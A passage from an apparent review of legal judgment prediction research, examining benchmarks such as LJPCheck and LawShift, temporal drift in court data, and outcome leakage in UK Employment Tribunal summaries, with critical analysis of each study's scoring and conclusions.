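To test the presumption of innocence, the researchers deleted all the sentences about one element of the crime and expected the model to answer "innocent". Lawformer kept the original charge in 92% of cases when the subject was deleted and in 71% when the conduct was deleted. The 71% is more worrying because those texts no longer described the criminal act. Deleting the subject is a weaker test, since a reader who isn't told the defendant's age would normally assume the defendant is an adult.

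The models' training data also included very few innocent people. The collection of Xiao and colleagues contains none, so An and colleagues added 462 from cases that prosecutors had dropped, but only half of these went into the training set. A guiding case from the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), the country's highest prosecution office, shows why such people are missing from the data. The suspect had stolen several times, but the thefts were too minor to count as a crime, and the prosecutors refused to approve the arrest. A case that ends there produces no judgment to train on. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) proposes predicting the prosecutors' decisions as well.

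### How legal professionals shaped LJPCheck

*LJPCheck* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a much broader set of tests, with 10,800 cases for 23 functions. It uses functional testing, a method from software engineering where a tester lists what a program should be able to do, writes inputs for each function and checks the outputs without looking inside the program.

Zhang and colleagues drew up the list from papers published between 2017 and 2023 and from interviews of 60 to 80 minutes. They interviewed seven people who had used prediction systems (a judge, two lawyers, two members of corporate legal departments and two law students) and three people without legal training. The interviewees reported problems with cases involving several charges, so the researchers added a test for these. Several also wanted systems to explain their predictions, but the researchers did not include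 a test for this because they had no standard for a correct explanation.

Eight of the functions concern fairness, which requires that the prediction not depend on names, gender, ethnicity, education, date, place or certain combinations of these. Eleven concern facts that should matter. Six of those cover the defining facts of particular crimes, and five cover factors that affect the sentence, such as surrender or mental illness. The remaining four cover minor crimes, serious crimes, cases with several charges, and cases in which the court convicts but imposes no punishment.

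Another panel, of two lawyers and a judge, checked the finished cases. The lawyers independently assessed whether each edit had worked and whether the expected answer was right, and the judge settled their disagreements. The lawyers accepted 89.5% and 91.3% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.712, a measure of agreement beyond chance. These figures imply that they agreed on about 95% of the cases and both rejected about 7%. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they removed or repaired the rejected cases. If they left them in unchanged, even a perfect model would fail some tests.

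### One test of each type

A *minimum functionality test* checks a simple ability with a short invented case. In the theft template, a defendant sneaks into a house and steals something of a stated value. The researchers fill in the name, verb, items and value from lists. In one case, Wang steals wallets worth 2,600 yuan, and the right answer is theft with a sentence of up to 36 months. The detail about sneaking in is a decoy that could lead a model to predict illegal entry. A model that answered "theft, 39 months" passed on the charge but failed on the sentence.

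One invariance test removes the date from a case in which Zhang poses as an estate agent on 15 June 2022 and tricks Wang into transferring 50,000 yuan. The researchers expect the prediction to stay the same. One model still predicted fraud, but its predicted sentence fell from 65 months to 59.

The directional test on voluntary surrender uses the case of Lu, who hit someone while driving without a licence. Adding that Lu called the police and surrendered should shorten the predicted sentence, but the prediction rose from 12 months to 20. Most directional tests in the suite instead delete a mitigating fact, which should lengthen the predicted sentence.

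The last type is a *real case test*, which uses an unedited case and its recorded outcome. In one, Xu collided with a taxi, later caught up with the driver and injured his nose in a fight. The model has to predict both a traffic offence and intentional injury. To make these tests harder, Zhang and colleagues included combinations of charges that never appeared in the training data.

### What the ordinary benchmark had missed

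They trained five models on the smaller version of the collection by Xiao and colleagues and ran the tests on them. Rformer was well ahead on the ordinary benchmark, predicting 87.18% of charges correctly. The first row of the table gives the percentage correct, and the other rows give the percentage of tests failed.

| | TOPJUDGE | Lawformer | NeurJudge | Dependent-T5 | Rformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
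| Ordinary benchmark, charge (correct) | 75.7 | 77.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Exemption from punishment | 94.9 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 78.3 |
| Several charges, charge | 56.7 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 33.0 | 60.8 |
| Theft template, charge | 27.7 | 34.7 | 22.8 | 17.1 | 23.0 |
| Date removed, sentence | 10.4 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| Voluntary surrender, sentence | 50.1 | 52.1 | 34.8 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Mental illness, sentence | 54.8 | 70.8 | 49.4 | 76.5 | 80.7 |

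Rformer's lead did not carry over to most of these tests. It failed 78.3% of the exemption tests, though the other models failed more. Removing the date changed its predicted sentence in 26.6% of cases, and it failed 80.7% of the mental-illness tests, more than any other model. Of the five models, NeurJudge had the lowest charge accuracy on the benchmark but the lowest failure rate on every sentencing factor.

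Zhang and colleagues then retrained Rformer on nearly eight times as much data. Its failure rate fell from 23.0% to 8.7% on the theft template, from 60.8% to 47.0% on cases with several charges, and from 26.6% to 18.6% on the date test. The failure rate on exemptions hardly improved, from 78.3% to 75.4%, and results for four of the five sentencing factors got slightly worse.

They also tried Rformer with a larger version of BERT as its encoder. The failure rate fell from 69.0% to 62.5% on repeat offending and by two or three points on mental illness and attempted crimes, but it rose on surrender and forgiveness by the victim. The researchers conclude that a larger encoder is necessary. These results are weak evidence for that conclusion, since differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance with 300 to 500 cases per test.

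### How the suite counts a failure

The failure rates depend heavily on definitions in the paper's appendix. For invariance tests on sentence length, the researchers round both predictions to whole months and count any difference as a failure. A change from 12.4 to 12.6 months therefore fails, while a larger change from 11.6 to 12.4 passes. A one-month change in a ten-year sentence also fails, though lawyers would consider it negligible. Rformer's 26.6% failure rate therefore counts every case in which removing the date changed the rounded prediction, regardless of the size of the change.

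A directional test accepts a much wider range of changes in sentence length. When the researchers delete a mention of surrender, any increase of at least a month passes, up to 1.8 times the original sentence. A prediction fails if it stays the same, moves the wrong way or rises too far, and the published rates don't separate these three outcomes. For mental illness, it would be useful to know whether the diagnosis had no effect on Rformer's predicted sentences or made them longer.

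For real cases, a predicted sentence passes if it is within 25% of the actual one. One man in the test set was sentenced to two months for drunk driving, so only a prediction of exactly two months passes. For a defendant sentenced to 15 years (180 months), any prediction from 135 to 225 months would pass. Four of the five models failed more often on sentences for minor crimes than on those for serious ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges take more care over serious cases and so disagree less, but the narrower margin for short sentences may be enough to explain the difference.

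The exemption test accepts only a sentence of zero, so a prediction of one month fails just as a prediction of ten years does. Only 6.4% of the training cases had no punishment, and training a model to keep its average error small does little to push it toward predicting exactly zero. Because the tests differ in these ways, it makes sense to compare models on the same test but not to conclude that exemptions are three times as hard as dates.

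### Sensitivity and stability

Zhang and colleagues' most important finding is that the models that responded better to sentencing factors also responded more to irrelevant details. They suggest that this may be unavoidable because the models learn from every detail of the text without identifying which ones are legally relevant. The table averages the failure rates for sentence prediction over the eight invariance tests and the five directional tests.

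| Model | Invariance tests failed (%) | Directional tests failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurJudge | 24.0 | 45.8 |
| Rformer | 19.2 | 68.3 |
| Lawformer | 17.9 | 61.9 |
| TOPJUDGE | 7.3 | 57.2 |
| Dependent-T5 | 6.4 | 69.3 |

NeurJudge and Dependent-T5 fit the finding of a trade-off between stability and responsiveness well. NeurJudge was the least stable and the most responsive, and Dependent-T5 was the opposite. But TOPJUDGE was almost as stable as Dependent-T5 and was the second most responsive to the sentencing factors, while Rformer did badly on both. The four models other than NeurJudge show no clear trade-off. NeurJudge also has a component that separates the facts relevant to sentencing from the rest, which may explain its responsiveness better than a general sensitivity to wording.

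The scoring alone can produce a trade-off between invariance and directional tests. A model that predicts 24 months for everyone passes every invariance test and fails every directional one. A model that changes its predicted sentence at random after every edit, raising it half the time, fails every invariance test but passes about half of the directional ones, as long as its increases stay below the cap. The second model looks more responsive to the law, even though neither model has learned any law.

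A failure rate of around 50% on a directional test is therefore no evidence that a model understands the factor. TOPJUDGE failed 50.1% of the surrender tests, which is what random changes in its predictions would produce. Of the five models, only NeurJudge failed fewer than half the tests for at least one sentencing factor. To help interpret such figures, the researchers could also delete a neutral sentence of the same length from each case and check whether deleting the surrender lengthens the predicted prison term more often than this control does.

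The two variants of Rformer suggest that stability can improve without much loss of responsiveness. With more data, the average failure rate on invariance tests fell from 19.2% to 14.6%, while the rate on directional tests rose by less than a point. With the larger encoder, both averages fell by about two points. Neither change came close to eliminating the failures on directional tests.

### When the date and the place matter

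LJPCheck treats date and place, like a defendant's name, as irrelevant, but both can affect the outcome under Chinese law. The Criminal Law punishes theft of a "fairly large" amount, and the country's highest court and prosecution office set the threshold in a joint interpretation. According to Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013), they raised it from 500 to 1,000 yuan in April 2013, so a theft of 700 yuan could be a crime before the change and fall below the threshold after it. The intervals between dates also matter, because three thefts within two years count as "multiple thefts", which can be criminal even when the amounts are small.

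Provinces set their own figures within this framework. Hao and Ma (2015), in *A Discussion on the Issue of Amount Accumulation of Two Theft*, give thresholds of 1,000 yuan for Henan and 2,000 for Jilin. They discuss a man who stole 700 yuan in Henan and 800 in Jilin. The total of 1,500 yuan passes the Henan threshold but not the Jilin one, and legal scholars disagree about whether to add the amounts and, if so, which threshold should apply.

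The kind of place can also matter. Xinhua reports that the threshold for theft can be halved in a disaster area. For robbery, LJPCheck's own answer key requires at least ten years if the crime took place in a home, on public transport or in a bank. In An and colleagues' closed-road example, the type of road decides the charge.

Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this in their appendix, which says that the date test assumes no relevant change in the law and that the place test assumes provisions that are not specific to one locality. But the provincial thresholds are easy to overlook because they aren't in the Criminal Law itself. The researchers also replace dates and place names with an X rather than with other dates and places, so there is no second date for which to check whether the same law applied. Masking tests whether a model can do without the information, and a careful lawyer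 who no longer knew the province might well answer differently.

This objection probably affects only a minority of the test cases, those in which the amount lies near a threshold. It also can't explain most of the instability. NeurJudge's predicted sentence changed in 22.0% of cases when the researchers masked people's names, which have no legal significance, compared with 29.0% for dates. The gap is wider for Rformer, at 11.1% and 26.6%, but the results provide no evidence that it had learned the thresholds.

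The missing dates cause a clearer problem in the bribery templates. One describes an official who took 20,000 yuan, and its answer key, which uses bands starting at 5,000 yuan, prescribes one to seven years. Steptoe explains in *PRC Promulgates New Legal Interpretations for Criminal Cases Involving Bribery and Corruption* that an amendment to the Criminal Law later removed the fixed amounts. Cao (2016), in *Corruption threshold raised by new judicial interpretation*, reports a new threshold of 30,000 yuan from April 2016. According to the South China Morning Post, smaller bribes of at least 10,000 yuan could still lead to prosecution if the case was relatively serious. The right answer therefore depends on a date that the template doesn't give.

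The old answer key may still match what the models learned, since the collection of Xiao and colleagues comes from relatively early judgments, as *JPO* (2026) points out, but it would mislead a defendant today. In May 2026, a further judicial interpretation aligned the thresholds for bribing company staff with those for bribing officials (Morrison Foerster, *China's New Approach for Corruption Cases Through New Judicial Interpretation*). After LJPCheck, several of its developers built a separate benchmark for changes in statutes, presented in *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

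Most of the invariance tests survive, some of them only with conditions:

| Edit | When the prediction should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Name, gender, ethnicity or education | For all the crimes in the suite's templates |
| Date | If the new date falls under the same rules and the intervals between events stay the same |
| Place name | If the same threshold applies in both places and the kind of place stays the same |
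| Date and place together | If both sets of conditions hold |

For some crimes, the place condition is easy to meet. 张 and 阚 (2016), in *三部门:电信网络诈骗价值3000元以上可判刑*, report uniform national thresholds of 3,000, 30,000 and 500,000 yuan for telephone and online fraud, so moving such a fraud from Henan to Jilin should change nothing. For ordinary theft, a tester would have to look up the provincial figures first. Newer systems can do this themselves. *LegalEvolver* (2026), for example, gives a model tools for searching statutes, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. If such a system used the province to find the right threshold, LJPCheck's place test could penalise it for applying the law correctly.

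Even the tests on personal details suit some uses better than others. 胡, 马 and 赵 (2023), in *量刑确定性的实证研究*, analysed real theft sentences and found that factors outside the law, including the defendant's identity and the judge's experience, significantly affected them. As with the names of countries and judges, a forecasting system might therefore be more accurate if it used such factors, even if this made it fail a fairness test that a system advising the judge should pass.

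## LawShift: predicting judgments after a statute changes

An amendment can change the right prediction for a case while the description of the case stays the same. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from Chinese inheritance law. Under the old Succession Law, the descendants of a child who had died before their parent could inherit in that child's place. The Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, extended this right to the children of a brother or sister who had died. If a woman dies and her only close relative is her late brother's daughter, the niece can inherit in her father's place only under the new rule.

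A model trained on judgments from before 2021 would probably get this case wrong, even though it had not learned a shortcut. Kinship was and still is the legal reason for the outcome, but its effect has changed. Hiding kinship from the model, as researchers did with the respondent state in the Strasbourg cases, would only make the model worse.

If x is the description of a case and y its outcome, an amendment changes p(y | x), the outcome that follows from given facts, and may leave the descriptions as they were. A new court template that changes only the writing style alters p(x), the kinds of descriptions a model receives, but the same facts still lead to the same result. A good model should account for the amendment and ignore the new template.

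### How LawShift rewrites a statute

Han and colleagues built LawShift to test whether prediction models follow changes in the law. They divide an article of law into six components: the subject, the action, the object, an objective condition, a subjective condition and the prison term. A revision can widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the prison term. This gives 31 types of revision. For each type, LawShift includes an original and a revised set of articles, along with original and revised cases.

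No court has ruled under an invented statute, so there are no recorded outcomes to compare the predictions with. LawShift instead uses *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester specifies how a prediction should respond to a change. Some tests are minimal cases that check a single ability, and others compare a model's predictions before and after the statute changes. The pass rate is the share of test cases in which the model gives the expected output.

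Suppose an article reads: "Anyone who intentionally damages another person's property, causing a large loss, faces up to three years in prison." Zhao kicks in the door of a neighbour's car in a private garage and causes a large loss. Under this original article, a model predicts a conviction and ten months in prison.

| Revision | Component | Expected prediction for Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| The article now also covers data | Object, wider | Conviction, ten months |
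| The article no longer covers vehicles | Object, narrower | No conviction |
| The damage must happen in a public place | Objective condition, added | No conviction |
| The maximum falls to six months | Prison term, lower | Conviction, at most six months |

The tester can also edit the case so that Zhao damaged the car on a public street. He would still be guilty after the third revision, so a model that acquits everyone once the article mentions public places would fail on this version.

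### Stable predictions and missed amendments

Han and colleagues tested five models, including neural networks, pre-trained language models and large language models. They report that the models were reliable when a revision to the statute should leave the prediction unchanged, but performed poorly when it required a different outcome.

As with the invariance tests in LJPCheck, the first half of this result is weak evidence of understanding. A model that ignores the statute and always gives Zhao ten months passes the test with the wider object and fails the other three. It would be more informative to count a revision as passed only if the model correctly judges both a case the revision affects and a similar case it does not affect. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) also separates "should-change" and "should-not-change" tests, but it changes the facts rather than the statute.

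The large language models adapted better than the other models only when the revision changed the penalty. This may be because a model can take a new maximum penalty directly from the article, whereas it has to apply a narrower scope to the facts. A classifier that receives only the facts cannot adapt to any revision until someone retrains it. This may partly explain why Han and colleagues found that a model's architecture strongly affected its ability to adapt.

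The researchers also compared explicit revisions with implicit ones, which reword the article. In Zhao's case, an explicit revision might exclude vehicles by name, while an implicit one might limit the article to "household contents". All the models did better on explicit revisions, and the researchers suggest that the models may match keywords without understanding the text. But implicit revisions could be harder for people too, so law students' scores on the same cases would help interpret the gap.

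*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark for Taiwanese law, describes LawShift's finding as models relying on outdated legal concepts from their training data. That is plausible, but a low pass rate could also mean that a model misapplies the new article. Testing the same model without any article would help distinguish the two. If its predictions were the same as with the revised article, it would be relying on its training data, but if they differed and the ones made with the article were still wrong, it would at least be using the text.

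### What a random split hides

LawShift tests one known revision at a time. Over a longer period, the law, the mix of cases and the language of judgments change together. Whether a test reveals this depends on how researchers divide the data.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten years, and an amendment after the eighth year reverses the outcome in 30% of later cases. In a random split, about 160 of the 200 test cases come from before the amendment and 40 from after it. A model that has learned the old rule perfectly gets about 12 cases wrong, so its accuracy is 94%. In a chronological split, researchers train the model on the first eight years and test it on the last two, so all 200 test cases come from after the amendment. The same model gets about 60 wrong, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

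A random split can also let the model guess a case's date. If the court introduced a new template in the year of the amendment, the model could use the layout to decide which rule applied, and might get every case right. This shortcut would fail as soon as the law changed again without a new template.

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, tested how the age of training data affects prediction, using about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. They trained models on cases up to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019, splitting the training cases into an older and a more recent half. When predicting which provisions the court found violated, a model trained on the older half had a macro-F1 of 47.7, and one trained on the recent half 52.3. When predicting which provisions applicants invoked, the scores were 43.8 and 49.1. The standard deviations were up to six points, so the size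 of the gap is uncertain. However, training on the recent half also gave better results on all four of their other datasets, in which British and EU legislation is classified by topic. Training on both halves gave the best macro-F1 on every dataset.

Santosh and colleagues also compared vocabularies, using a measure that is zero for identical word distributions and rises as they diverge. Among cases with the same violated provision, the older half scored 0.306 against the test cases and the recent half 0.247, so the vocabulary had changed even among cases with the same label. This comparison cannot distinguish a change in the law from a change in writing style. They acknowledge that finding a change in the court's case law would require nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. LawShift creates such pairs artificially.

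### Training in time order

Most researchers shuffle their training cases, but ChronosLex trains a model on them in chronological order, one period at a time, up to the present. The model may adapt too closely to recent cases and forget older ones that still matter, so Santosh and colleagues added methods from *continual learning*, which aim to preserve earlier knowledge. *Experience replay* mixes stored older cases into each new round of training. *LoRA* freezes the original network and trains only small added matrices.

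They also tried methods for finding features with a stable relationship to the outcome, including Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, and treated each time window as a separate environment.

They repeatedly trained on everything up to a given year and tested on the next, so that the results would not depend on one unusual test period. Medvedeva and colleagues' odd results for 2020 show why this is sensible. The table gives average F1 scores for the Strasbourg cases.

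| Training method | Violated, macro | Violated, micro | Invoked, macro | Invoked, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases shuffled | 51.4 | 69.3 | 47.2 | 74.9 |
| In time order | 49.9 | 68.3 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
| In time order, with replay | 51.8 | 70.2 | 47.5 | 74.9 |
| In time order, with LoRA | 52.5 | 70.4 | 47.1 | 75.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 48.7 | 76.3 | 45.8 | 73.4 |

Training in time order did slightly worse than shuffling the cases unless the researchers added protection against forgetting, and even then it gained at most about a point. Santosh and colleagues write that every continual learning method beat shuffling on all measures and datasets, but three of the five had a lower macro-F1 than shuffling for invoked provisions. They suspect that spurious signals of the kind identified in 2022 limited the gains on a single fixed test period. Such signals persist from year to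 year, so reordering the cases does not remove them.

They also write that the invariance methods all did worse than shuffling. That is true of macro-F1, but invariant risk minimisation beat shuffling by seven points on micro-F1 for violated provisions, which suggests that it favoured the common provisions. The method has a more basic problem when the law changes. After the inheritance reform, it could discard the fact that the claimant is a niece, because its effect differs between periods.

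*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) presents the successor to ChronosLex. The new system starts with one small added module and creates another whenever the incoming text differs enough from earlier text. For each new text, it combines the most relevant modules. The evaluation measured how well the system modelled and generated legal text, not whether it predicted outcomes. Both systems learn from existing texts, so they can adapt to a new law only after it has appeared in their training data, which is too late to help someone whose case is among the first under an amendment.

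Drift also occurs outside Strasbourg. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained each model on Ukrainian decisions from one of three periods (2008 to 2013, 2014 to 2021 and 2022 to 2026) and tested it on all three. Performance fell severely when models were tested on periods later than the one they were trained on. The periods follow the course of the war with Russia, which presumably affected the kinds of cases that reached the courts as well as the law, so the loss does not measure legal change alone.

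### Choosing between the old law and the new

LawShift gives the model the revised articles to apply. In a real case, someone first has to work out which version of the law governs. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened (non-retroactivity). A court ruling in 2023 on a dispute about a guarantee from 2016 may therefore have to use the law from before the Civil Code. The newer law can apply in exceptional cases, for example where it fills a gap or better protects the parties' rights.

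Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them applying the Civil Code and half the earlier statutes. They gave nine large language models the facts and the plaintiff's claims and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. The score is the number of correct provision-version pairs divided by the number of provisions that either the model or the court selected, so a correct provision in the wrong version earns no credit.

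Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law applied. Depending on the model, 69 to 94% of the weighted errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. Yet when Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly 88 to 100% of the time. Every model also answered more than 80% of questions about the transitional rules correctly.

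Reminding the models to consider the timing of events and retroactivity, without giving them a rule for choosing a version of the statute, raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the setting, up from below 0.03. Because these figures cover only old-law cases, they don't show whether the models became better at choosing the right version or just more willing to choose the old one.

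These errors are the opposite of those in LawShift, where models kept applying the old law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, describe both problems in German law, using 312 expert-validated questions. Models applied superseded rules when an amendment came after their training data ended, and they preferred newer provisions when a historical version governed. A tendency to use the most familiar version would explain all these results. Models from 2026 have probably seen a lot of text about the Civil Code, but none about an amendment that a researcher has just invented.

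### How realistic are invented amendments?

An invented amendment is useful for testing because it is new to the model. If the model applies it correctly to both affected and unaffected cases, it must have used the text it received. Success on a well-known reform may only reflect commentary in the model's training data.

But isolated revisions are much simpler than most reforms. China's Civil Code has 1,260 articles and replaced several statutes at once, so a lawyer may have to combine changes in different places. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses real amendments instead. Law students identified significant revisions across 13 versions of China's criminal, criminal procedure and civil procedure laws from 2000 to 2025, and recorded when each provision was in force.

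Knowing the exact dates is not enough to determine which version of the law applies. If the woman in the inheritance example died in 2019 and the court ruled in 2022, the date of death would normally point to the old law, under which the niece could not inherit in her father's place. But the lack of any other heir might justify an exception that applies the new law. A model that always used the law in force at the time of death, or always used the law in force at the time of the ruling, would miss this.

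Interpretation by later courts is harder to reproduce. In Zhao's case, the researcher can decide that a private garage is not a public place. If the damage had happened in the shared stairwell of a block of flats, the right answer might be unclear until a higher court ruled. Tests with a single expected answer have to avoid such cases, even though clients are most likely to need advice on them soon after an amendment.

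An amendment can also affect what people record. A judgment might not have mentioned the location of the damage before it mattered. Once the statute required a public place, police and lawyers would have a reason to describe the scene in detail. Applying the new article to old case descriptions would therefore leave out facts that a real case under the new law would include. Editing the cases, as Han and colleagues do, can supply the missing facts, but the researcher then decides which facts to include.

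The version of a statute matters in a large share of cases. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for Thai law, compared the statutes cited by courts with the versions in force on 1 September 2026 and found that most decisions cited law that had since changed. It also surveyed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found 44 whose reference answers cited statutes. Only nine recorded the version, and none graded models on choosing the right one.

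## Leaked outcomes in UK Employment Tribunal decisions

A model can seem to apply the right law to the right facts because the text it reads already contains the court's answer. Watson and colleagues measured this problem in UK Employment Tribunal decisions by removing phrases that reveal the outcome and comparing the scores before and after. They could not replace the judgments with earlier documents, as Medvedeva and colleagues had done in Strasbourg, because researchers can rarely get the claim forms and the employers' responses.

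### From a judgment to an 80-word summary

The dataset covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model receives a description of about six words and a factual summary of about 80 words. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The other 11.7% had some other result, such as a postponed decision.

DeepSeek extracted the claim descriptions from the judgments, along with the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims. For the 1,128 test claims, a legal expert read the full judgments and recorded the outcomes. Watson and colleagues kept all the claims from a judgment in the same set, which avoids the problem with siblings in Zambrano's study. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law then read only the descriptions and summaries of the test claims. They predicted each outcome and marked any text that revealed it. In 289 claims, about a quarter of the test set,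 at least one student marked text as leaking the outcome.

The summaries come from an earlier project by Xie, Steffek and colleagues, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024). They gave GPT-4 the whole judgment and asked for the facts, claims, outcome, reasons and several other items in one pass. The published prompt lists the facts and the outcome as separate items but contains no instruction to keep outcome statements out of the facts, although Watson and colleagues describe it as designed to do so.

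A summary can reveal the result even when no single phrase gives it away. According to one summary, a business adviser who claimed a redundancy payment was 70, had worked for eight complete years and earned £496 a week. A tribunal needs these three figures to calculate the payment. It would have had less reason to record them if it had rejected the claim, and the adviser did win.

### Picking 200 phrases out of 5,000

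For most of their analysis, Watson and colleagues used a classifier based on counts of the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. DeepSeek then sorted these phrases into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage, according to whether each could plausibly disclose the tribunal's decision. It had no access to the outcomes or to the classifier's weights for the phrases. It flagged 200 of them, or 4%.

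The flagged phrase "claimant failed to" pointed to a loss. "Sought to amend" suggests a procedural decision. The classifier gave very large weights to flagged phrases more often than to other phrases, so it relied heavily on at least some of the flagged ones.

The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which pointed to a win. This is a doubtful choice, because an employee claiming unpaid wages could write this phrase on the claim form before any hearing. If wage claims succeed more often than discrimination claims, the phrase is a legitimate clue.

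A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories. They agreed with each other on whether a phrase was leakage in 73% of cases. DeepSeek's labels matched the candidate's in 67% of cases and the professor's in 53%. Since DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases as leakage, a reviewer who called every phrase leakage would also have matched DeepSeek's labels in 67% of cases, and one who tossed a coin would have matched them in about half.

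Watson and colleagues consider the list good enough because their experiments need broad coverage of the strongest cues rather than perfect precision. But the check provides little evidence of coverage, because only ten of the reviewed phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had classified as harmless. If one in ten of those 4,800 revealed the outcome, the list would have missed 480 phrases, more than twice as many as it contains.

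### Three interventions

Training a classifier on only the 200 phrases tests whether they are sufficient to predict outcomes. Masking them in the test claims, without retraining the model, tests whether the model relies on them. Removing them before training tests whether a model can compensate by learning from the rest of the text.

| Condition | Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
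|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Flagged phrases alone | 200 | 200 | 56.07 |
| Masked at test time | 5,000 | 4,800 | 60.85 |
| Retrained without them | 4,800 | 4,800 | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students | – | Full text | about 51 |

Always predicting a loss would score about 22 if the test set has the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, so the 200 phrases predict a great deal on their own. However, some of their predictive power may come from phrases that describe the type of claim, and Watson and colleagues don't report how well 200 equally common harmless phrases would do.

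They conclude from these results that leaked phrases inflate the scores of models trained on judgments, and that a model can still learn useful signals once the phrases are removed.

### How much do the leaks inflate the scores?

Masking the phrases at test time lowered the full model's score by only 1.4 points. If this were a drop in accuracy, it would mean 16 fewer correct predictions among the 1,128 claims. Whether that difference is more than noise depends on how many predictions changed in total. If masking changed only 16 predictions, all for the worse, chance would be an implausible explanation. But if it changed 100, making 58 wrong and 42 right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Watson and colleagues report neither these counts nor confidence intervals. Claims from the same judgment also share a summary, so the uncertainty is larger than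 it would be for 1,128 independent claims.

Watson and colleagues' other evidence is that all but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on the 289 leaking claims than on the 839 clean ones. The exception counted only single words, and they suggest that it missed the cues because cues usually take several words to express. For example, "dismissed" on its own can refer to an employee who lost a job or to a claim that failed.

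The gap doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, though, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. A summary is more likely to mention that the tribunal struck out a claim if the claim had an obvious defect, such as a missed deadline. A model might predict the outcome of such a claim correctly even without the sentence that reveals it. The mix of outcomes may also differ between the groups, and that alone can change macro-F1.

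The students had instructions to mark a claim only if the text explicitly stated the outcome, so claims with subtler hints counted as clean. This would have the opposite effect and make the gap too small. To separate these effects, researchers could delete the revealing sentence from each of the 289 claims and have the same model predict the outcome from both versions.

### What is left after masking?

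The retrained model scored 61.62, less than a point below the original. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that models can extract genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are removed. One of them, Steffek (2026), made the stronger claim that "shortcut learning can be remedied" in a Hamburg talk, *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*.

The result shows that the model can predict outcomes without these 200 phrases, but not what it used instead. Rather than saying that a claimant "failed to prove" something, a sentence could say that she "was unable to show" it or that there was "no evidence" for it, and either would reveal the outcome just as well.

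Parts of the flagged phrases may also remain. "The claimant failed to attend" contains three overlapping three-word phrases: "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to attend". If the researchers removed only the middle one from the model's vocabulary, the model could still use the other two as cues. Removing listed phrases would also not fix the redundancy summary, where the choice of facts suggests the result.

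Clues to the outcome can survive even after the words for the ruling are removed, as an early study of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases shows. In *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*, Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017) removed the words for each ruling, such as *cassation* (quashing the lower court's decision), from 126,865 case descriptions. They then found verb forms such as *casser* ("to quash") among the strongest remaining predictors and removed those too. Their classifier still had an F1 score of 97%. Its most informative phrases were expressions like *et pour être* ("and in order to be") rather than facts about the cases. Şulea and colleagues describe these expressions as formulaic wording typical of particular rulings.

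Harmless phrases on DeepSeek's list make the 200 phrases look more powerful than the leaks are, while leaks missing from the list make the recovery look more complete than it is. The disagreement between DeepSeek and the professor is therefore mainly a problem for the claim of sufficiency. The claim of recovery depends on the other 4,800 phrases, which hardly anyone checked.

### Why the students scored lower

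The classifier trained on the 200 phrases alone beat the PhD students, even though they had the full descriptions and summaries. This is weaker evidence against human experts than it seems, because the classifier had learned from 32,030 labelled claims with summaries in the same style. The summaries may also lack what a lawyer would look for. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes left out decisive details, such as the timing of a claim that the tribunal dismissed for being late.

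Macro-F1 may also have put the students at a disadvantage. In the earlier study, experts predicted one overall result per case and beat the best model, with a weighted F1 of 0.672 against 0.564. When Xie and colleagues counted partial wins as wins, the experts' F1 was 0.83 for wins, 0.80 for losses and zero for "other", a class with only 11 test cases. Macro-F1, the plain average of these three scores, is 0.54. The students' 51 could be low for the same reason, since a reader who expects a final ruling will rarely guess that the tribunal only postponed one. Phrases like "sought to amend" would help a classifier with these claims. Scores for each outcome would show whether this explains the students' lower score, but Watson and colleagues report only the average.

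### When the text names the statute

The leak can be much more direct in *statute prediction*, where the model has to predict which provisions apply. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) inspected random cases from two popular datasets and found that some texts named the provisions to be predicted.

One Indian case mentions a police report of offences under "Sections 498A, 506B, 324" of the Indian Penal Code. The correct answers were 498A, 324 and 406, so a program that copied the numbers would get two of the three right and wrongly include 506B. In another Indian case, all three correct sections appear in the text. A Strasbourg case about registered partnerships for different-sex couples mentions Articles 14 and 8, two of its three labels.

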